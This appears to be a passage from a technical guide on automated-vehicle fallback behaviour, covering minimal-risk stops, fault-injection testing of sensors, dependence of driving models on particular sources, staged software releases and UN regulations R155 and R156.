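At Level 2, the UN rules on EUR-Lex leave responsibility with the driver, so the driver may have to take over without warning. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 30 metres a second travels 45 metres before responding. An alert immediately before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, comes too late for the driver to react.

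UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and a later one allows up to 130 and lane changes, according to *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. When the system prompts the driver to take over, it must switch off anything else the driver is using on the car's built-in displays. If the driver does not respond, the system must be able to stop the car, according to the regulation's introduction on MarkLines.

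The system must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before it begins this stop, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's usual limit for such a stop, takes another 160 metres. A Level 3 car that loses a sensor may therefore have to drive itself for another half a kilometre using only its remaining sources.

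Ten seconds is not always enough for the driver either. In a 2017 simulator study of non-urgent handovers, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control.

Global UN regulations for automated driving, adopted in June, extend beyond lane keeping (UN News, 2026). They distinguish features that need a person as a fallback from those that don't, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT. The car must check that the person is ready before it hands over. If nobody responds, it must bring itself to a controlled state, which the rules call a "mitigated risk condition". A related regulation on vehicle approval will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object (United Nations, 2026).

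### When stopping is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe it as the state with the least risk in the current situation, which may still be unacceptably risky. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a car cannot minimise risk if it stops without taking its surroundings into account.

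Stopping in a motorway lane is usually much more dangerous than stopping on the hard shoulder or in a town. If 1,500 vehicles an hour use the lane, a car stopped there for ten minutes depends on 250 drivers noticing it in time. Even the hard shoulder can become dangerous if the traffic changes.

Once the car has stopped, remote staff may have to choose between leaving it there, returning it to traffic and moving it slowly to a better place. Kröger and Brettin point out that moving it can make matters worse, because the connection might drop halfway, a faulty car might swerve into the next lane, and other drivers might not expect a stationary car to start moving.

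Rules can also prolong the stop. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave the stopped state only after its own checks, or a person, confirm that the cause is gone. The ISO 23793-1 standard always requires human involvement. In Switzerland, if the car cannot move off by itself, only a driver who is physically present may move it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the standards body SAE noted in April 2026 that the draft UN rules did not require manufacturers to report a car that had stopped in an unsafe place.

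When many cars in a fleet stop at once, as robotaxis did during San Francisco's power cut, there may not be enough safe places for them. An emergency bay might hold five cars, so a sixth would have to stop in the lane or drive on. A shared false alarm can also stop many cars at once. If an update makes every car reject camera images in low sun, hundreds could stop within minutes of each other.

An operator with some warning can take cars off the road gradually and send them to different places. A car that has lost its connection needs several stored stopping places to choose from. If the only option for every car is the same nearby car park, the first arrivals may block the entrance.

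### Stopping too often or continuing too long

In the false-alarm example, only one alarm in 37 is real. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if driving on with a real fault is at least 37 times as harmful as a stop. That may be true for a car that can pull into an empty lay-by, but probably not for one that would have to stop in a motorway lane. As with an unconfirmed warning from another vehicle, the car can slow down at the first alarm and stop only if it gets stronger evidence.

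The best place to stop also depends on the fault. Suppose help takes 30 minutes to arrive, and a car accumulates 10 units of risk a minute while stopped in a motorway lane, 1 while stopped on the hard shoulder, and 20 while driving with a weak sensor.

Stop in the lane: 30 × 10 = 300 units

Drive for a minute to the hard shoulder, then wait: 1 × 20 + 30 × 1 = 50 units

Driving on is much better here. If the fault is in the steering and driving carries 300 units of risk a minute, the second total rises to 330 and the car should stop at once. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because such stops are rare and conditions vary. But the calculation shows why a designer needs to know how often the car stops, where, and for how long.

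Better detection doesn't help if the fallback is too weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed the failures that remained after its monitor was added to an automated driving system. Only 30% involved late or missed detection. Most failures came after the fallback had started, because it could not always recover in dense traffic or where the route left little room.

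Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping a car out of places where it could not stop with acceptable risk, even if it can drive there well. A long tunnel without a hard shoulder might then be outside the car's operational design domain. The car would take a longer route, which has its own risk, so the designer would have to compare the risks of the two routes.

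## Testing with sources removed and controlling changes

A fallback that looks sound in a design document can still fail the first time a car needs it. Engineers check for this with *fault injection*, deliberately making a source fail and recording what the car does. They have to repeat many of these tests whenever a sensor, supplier or model changes.

### Four faults and five settings

A basic test programme removes, delays, freezes and corrupts the data from each source in the dependency inventory. Freezing repeats the last value with new time stamps, and corrupting substitutes values that look valid. Removing a source mainly tests the fallback, because software can easily detect that nothing is arriving. Freezing and corrupting mainly test the monitors, so a car that copes well without its lidar may still crash when the lidar repeats an old scan.

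The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues can inject faults in bursts and label every affected frame. Testers can use those labels to measure how long the car takes to detect a fault and to return to normal once good data resumes.

| Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | Whether software detects objects and faults in thousands of real scenes | What happens next, because the recording stays the same when the car brakes |
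| Simulation | Whether the car crashes, stops or recovers, even in situations too dangerous to stage | How real sensors and computers behave |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (the real computer drives a simulated car) | Delays, overloads and restarts | Real dirt, tyres and brakes |
| Test track | Real braking with a covered lens or a loosened mounting | Rare events and dense traffic |
| Public road | How often faults and false alarms occur | The response to dangerous faults, which testers cannot safely inject |

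On public roads, testers can use *shadow mode*. One copy of the software drives with all its sources, while a second copy receives the same data with one source removed and controls nothing. Testers then compare the two copies' plans. The comparison is useful for only a few seconds at a time, because the traffic responds to how the first copy drives.

The choice of manoeuvre matters as much as the choice of setting. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports hardware-in-the-loop tests in which driving software lost some of its camera frames. When the loss rose from 1% to 10%, the success rate for overtaking fell from 97% to 55%, while the rate for following another vehicle fell only from nearly 100% to 94%. A team that tested lost frames only when following another vehicle would therefore miss most of the problem.

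### Choosing among 190 pairs

A system with 20 sources can lose one source in 20 ways and two in 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 ways. Applying the four faults to each source gives 80 single-source tests and 190 × 4 × 4 = 3,040 paired tests. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes for each run, including setup. At that rate, running 100 scenarios for every single-source test takes 1,600 hours, or about 67 days on one test rig. Running 100 scenarios for every paired test takes 60,800 hours, or nearly seven years, before the team varies timing or severity.

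Automation removes only part of this work. Yuan and Kurdahi used a language model to write the test scenarios and estimated that this cut preparation time from 12 hours to 10 minutes for each type of fault. The test runs took as long as before.

The dependency inventory shows which pairs to test first:

- sources that share a power supply, clock, network, supplier or set of training data;
- a source and its replacement;
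- a source and whatever the car uses to detect its failure;
- a source that can stay wrong for weeks unnoticed, paired with each source that performs the same function.

There are two reasons to remove the satellite receiver and the lidar in the example inventory together. Matching lidar to the map can replace satellite positioning, and both sensors may use the satellite clock. A camera and a list of road closures have less in common, but it also makes sense to remove them together because each can reveal a closed lane that the other misses.

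This selection misses any connection that nobody has entered in the inventory, so the team should also test some of the remaining pairs at random. Suppose 150 pairs remain and 10 of them have a hidden connection. A random sample of 15 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the 10. Testing a different 15 for each release raises the chance of eventually including one.

### Pass criteria for satellite positioning

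The team needs to write its pass criteria before the tests, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the car does. These illustrative criteria are for the satellite receiver in a car travelling at 25 metres a second, with 0.8 metres to spare on each side within its lane.

| Fault | The car passes if |
|---|---|
| Removed for 60 seconds, with usable landmarks | It stays within 0.3 metres of its intended path and does not brake sharply |
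| Removed, with no usable landmarks | It begins a safe stop within 5 seconds |
| Delayed by 2 seconds | It rejects every position older than the inventory's 1-second limit |
| Frozen, with new time stamps | It rejects the position within 1 second, because the wheels show that the car is moving |
| Drifting sideways by 10 centimetres a second | It rejects the position before its own path is 0.3 metres off |

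The 5-second limit follows from the earlier dead-reckoning calculation, in which the sideways error used up the spare room after about 19 seconds. Braking from 25 metres a second at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes 12.5 seconds, so a car that starts braking within the 5-second limit stops within 17.5 seconds. A car that started with a heading error of 0.1 degrees would have only about 12 seconds, so it would need a stricter limit.

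As with labels, 299 runs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the runs vary in place, weather and traffic. Repeating one simulated bend 299 times would reveal little about the failure rate in other conditions.

### Fault injection in Baidu's driving software

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault into Apollo. They generated 100 simulated scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. They first ran each scenario without a fault and kept only those in which Apollo drove correctly, so they could attribute any later violation to the fault. A search program then adjusted each fault's settings to find the most harmful versions.

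| Fault | Scenarios with a violation, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Lidar turned out of alignment | 95 |
| Rain, snow or mud on the lidar | 86 |
| Some lidar beams lost | 61 |
| Cracked camera lens | 34 |
| Camera overexposed | 28 |
| Camera turned out of alignment | 0.6 |

Apollo tolerated a misaligned camera because lidar supplied the positions of objects, but it had no comparable substitute for the lidar. Apollo still relied on the camera at traffic lights. When a colour fault tinted the image red, Apollo identified green lights as red and stopped. When the tint was yellow, it identified yellow lights as green and drove through.

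Tian and colleagues combined faults only if they had the same cause, such as a bumpy road that moves both sensors. Strong light that affected the camera and lidar together greatly increased the number of violations.

The team also recreated some of the failures on a real vehicle, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. About 60% of the selected camera failures occurred again, as did about 80% of the lidar misalignment failures and 92% of those from strong light. This is good evidence that the simulated faults were realistic, although the team left out faults that might have damaged the equipment.

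A figure of 95 in the table means that the search program found a damaging misalignment in 95 scenarios. Because the program looked for harmful settings, the figures do not estimate how often a misaligned lidar would cause a violation or a crash on the road. Failing to reach the destination also counted as a violation, so a car that detected the fault and stopped safely could fail the test.

A second approach is to change the list of objects that perception software sends to the planner. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, with such faults switched on in about half of them. The odds of a collision were about 1 in 80 without the faults and 3.1 times as high with them. Missing vehicles multiplied the odds by 5.2, non-existent vehicles by 2.2, and data delays of 0.29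 or 0.58 seconds by 1.8.

These ratios probably understate the danger of a fault that is present. In half of the conditions, the software randomly selected at the start of each run whether to inject a fault for the whole run, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, about 82% of those runs had no fault, but the analysis still counted them as runs with faults switched on. However, the planner was deliberately simple, and a more cautious one might handle faults better.

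Together, the two methods can cover a whole chain of events. Introducing sensor faults shows how often a dirty lidar makes a vehicle disappear from the object list, and removing a vehicle from the list shows how the planner responds.

### Average accuracy can hide dependence

The most direct way to measure how much a model depends on a source is to test it with and without that source:

Dependence = 1 − (score without the source ÷ score with it)

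*LiteFusion* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors that use cameras and lidar. Their nuScenes detection scores are out of 100, and the last column shows the result of the formula.

| Detector | Cameras and lidar | Cameras only | Dependence on lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 7.1 | 90% |
| TransFusion | 70.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| MetaBEV | 71.5 | 42.6 | 40% |
| LiteFusion-L | 72.9 | 46.6 | 36% |

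BEVFusion and MetaBEV are almost equally accurate with both sensors, but MetaBEV scores six times as high without lidar. A developer who compared only the scores with both sensors would have no reason to prefer MetaBEV.

The measured loss also depends on the metric. Without lidar, *MambaFusion* lost about 20% of its nuScenes detection score but 33% of its mean average precision, so a report on dependence needs to state which metric it uses.

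An average over all objects can also hide dependence. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the camera detector was the only one to find 8.6% of all objects, 13.7% of pedestrians and 16.8% of traffic cones. If a car used every detection from both sensors, it would lose about an eighth of the objects it detects and more than a quarter of the cones without the camera. Losing the cones matters because a car may need them to recognise a closed lane.

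Some tests drop data at random, which makes long outages rare. *ModalPatch* (2026) drops camera and lidar inputs independently, at rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. At 10%, both inputs are missing 1% of the time, and the chance that five given consecutive frames from one sensor are all missing is 1 in 100,000. A power fault that removes both sensors for several seconds therefore needs its own test.

If removing a source hardly changes the score, either the model doesn't need the source or a model can score well on the test without it. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes earlier work on a common nuScenes planning test, in which removing the perception input left the results almost unchanged. The car's own speed and other motion data were enough to produce a good score.

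In *Driving on Memory*, Bosch researchers Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found a similar problem in a newer test. They replaced a model's live camera images with stored data from earlier drives at the same place, which could show a crossing but not whether anyone was on it. On NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second plan, the model scored 93.7 out of 100 with cameras, 91.1 with stored data and 72.9 with neither. The car's initial speed and acceleration often showed that the human driver had already begun to brake, and the model also drove cautiously.

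On Bench2Drive, where a simulated car drives whole routes from a standstill, the model scored 61.0 with cameras, 34.7 with memories and 11.6 with neither. In another simulator, on scenes with extra vehicles inserted, it scored 53.8 with cameras, 28.1 with memories and 39.2 with neither, so using memories was worse than using neither source. A test of dependence on cameras therefore has to include events that only live cameras can reveal, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

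### What to retest after a change

A test result applies to the versions of the sensors, data and software that the team tested. When a source changes, the team can use the inventory to find every function that uses it and every source that it replaces.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New camera version | Different colours or timing alter the model's results | Detection, calibration, timing and loss of the camera |
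| New map supplier | Different lane definitions, or the same survey as the backup map | Routes, positioning, conflicts with sensors and loss of either map |
| Changed weather feed | Inches replace millimetres, or a blank field becomes "no alert" | Conversion, age limits and every function that uses rainfall |
| Retrained model | The model relies more on one sensor than before | All source-removal tests for that model, and checks on its results |
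| Data drift | Nobody changed the car, but the roads have changed | Accuracy on recent, newly labelled data |

A retrained model needs the widest retest. Even if its average accuracy rises, it may have learned to depend more on lidar. The team should compare the old and new models on how much they depend on each source, as well as on overall score.

Data drift is harder to manage because no engineer requests it. Suppose a fleet reads the traffic lights at each of 500 junctions 200 times a day, and 1% of the readings are "unknown". If one junction gets new signals that the model cannot read at all, the share of unknown readings across the fleet rises only to 1.2%. A monitor that checks each junction separately would reveal the problem on the first day. It would still miss a signal that the model misreads with high confidence, which is one reason to keep labelling random samples.

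Expanding a service can also change the data quickly. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was deploying driverless cars to 15 US cities and that the cars kept encountering situations for which they had no scripted response.

### Staged release and rollback

In a *staged release*, a developer sends an update to a small part of the fleet, checks the results and then extends it to more cars. If 30 cars in a fleet of 3,000 receive the update and each drives ten hours a day, together they drive 2,100 hours in a week. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours has an 88% chance of appearing that week. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours has only a 2% chance, but it would occur about every three days across the full fleet.

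A small first stage therefore catches frequent faults but provides little evidence about rare ones. It also has to include the relevant conditions, because 2,100 hours of driving in dry weather cannot test an update that changes how the car drives in rain. The developer should decide in advance which results will stop the release.

*Rollback* returns cars to the previous software version, which works only if that version can still get the data it needs. If the new software uses a new map format and the supplier has already switched off the old one, restoring the old software leaves the car without a current map. The developer needs to keep the old feed running until the release is complete and to test the rollback. Cars with a new camera may have no older version to return to, because the old software never supported it.

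### What R155 and R156 require

Two UN regulations require parts of this process in countries that apply them. In the EU, they have covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply them.

UN Regulation 155 (R155), on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers, during development, production and use. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, add protections and test them. It must also monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The threats listed in R155 include false satellite signals and false messages from other vehicles, so some source-corruption tests can also serve as evidence of compliance.

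UN Regulation 156 (R156) covers software updates. The manufacturer must identify the vehicles an update is for, check that it is compatible with their configurations, and assess whether it affects safety or any approved system. The manufacturer must also protect updates against tampering and keep records. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

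That last requirement covers failed installations, so it does not guarantee a rollback when an update installs correctly and then makes the car drive worse. R156 also deals with changes to a vehicle's software, so it may not apply when an outside weather service changes its units. The developer's change process should cover both cases.

### Putting the results into a safety case

One claim in the safety case might be that the car stays in its lane or stops safely when the satellite positioning signal fails. The tests against the five criteria above would support this claim. The argument also relies on assumptions, such as how often the car passes a usable landmark, and the team has to check those on the road.

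Under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, teams reduce the risk from known scenarios and search for unknown ones. If fault injection shows that low sun disables both camera and lidar, the team has a known hazardous scenario and can change the design, restrict where and when the car drives, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests of random pairs and road tests help the team search for unknown scenarios. The safety case must also include the results of the ISO 26262 tests on broken hardware.

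UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address without prescribing a design or a pass mark. It also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show a claim in the safety case is no longer true. In the satellite example, one indicator could be how often a car drives for more than 12 seconds without a usable landmark. If this happened far more often than the team had assumed, the claim would need new evidence, even if no car had crashed.

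The UN regulation on automated driving systems also requires a safety case, track and road tests, monitoring of vehicles in service, and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. In early December 2026 it was not yet in force, and adoption was expected at the end of January 2027. The parallel global rules, which suit countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, take effect in a country only when it writes them into national law.

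### Learning from incidents and recalls

After an incident, the team should recreate it as a test and correct the inventory. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) gives an example from an autonomous race in Abu Dhabi in April 2024. A car lost its motion-sensor data for 400 milliseconds, and its estimated position went off the track. The software detected this, rejected the estimate and stopped the car safely.

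The engineers rebuilt the fault in simulation and found that the car could have kept driving for a while before the uncertainty in its position reached the limit for a safety stop. That limit was a variance of 0.03 square metres, or a standard deviation of about 17 centimetres. If the positioning software restarted before then, the car would not need to stop. The engineers could now test a faster restart or a different limit against the same fault.

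An operator could treat the Atlanta flood in the same way. In the inventory row for weather alerts, it would add the failure "alert arrives after the road floods" and a test in which a car approaches a flooded road with no alert. Other companies can do this too, but only if the public account of an incident is detailed enough.

Official reports often lack that detail. Waymo, for example, left the cause field blank in its construction-zone filing, so a regulator cannot tell whether the closure data was missing, late, wrong or unused. These faults need different remedies and tests. The regulator also cannot tell whether another operator buys the same closure data, so a common-cause failure across several companies could look like a series of unrelated incidents.

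Crash reports also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Nascimento and colleagues found that junctions were among the most common locations in US reports on automated vehicles and driver assistance from 2021 to 2025, but warned that the reports do not account for how much the vehicles drove in each place. The reports can still help testers choose what to test, though they may omit incidents without a crash, such as a car stopping in an unsafe place.

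Regulators can ask for more information, but the manufacturer may not have it, as the gaps in Tesla's crash data showed. The cause of an incident would be easier to find if cars recorded the age, version and status of every data source in the seconds before it. Manufacturers could then report on the recall form which sources the car was using and whether each was working, missing, late, wrong, altered or withdrawn.
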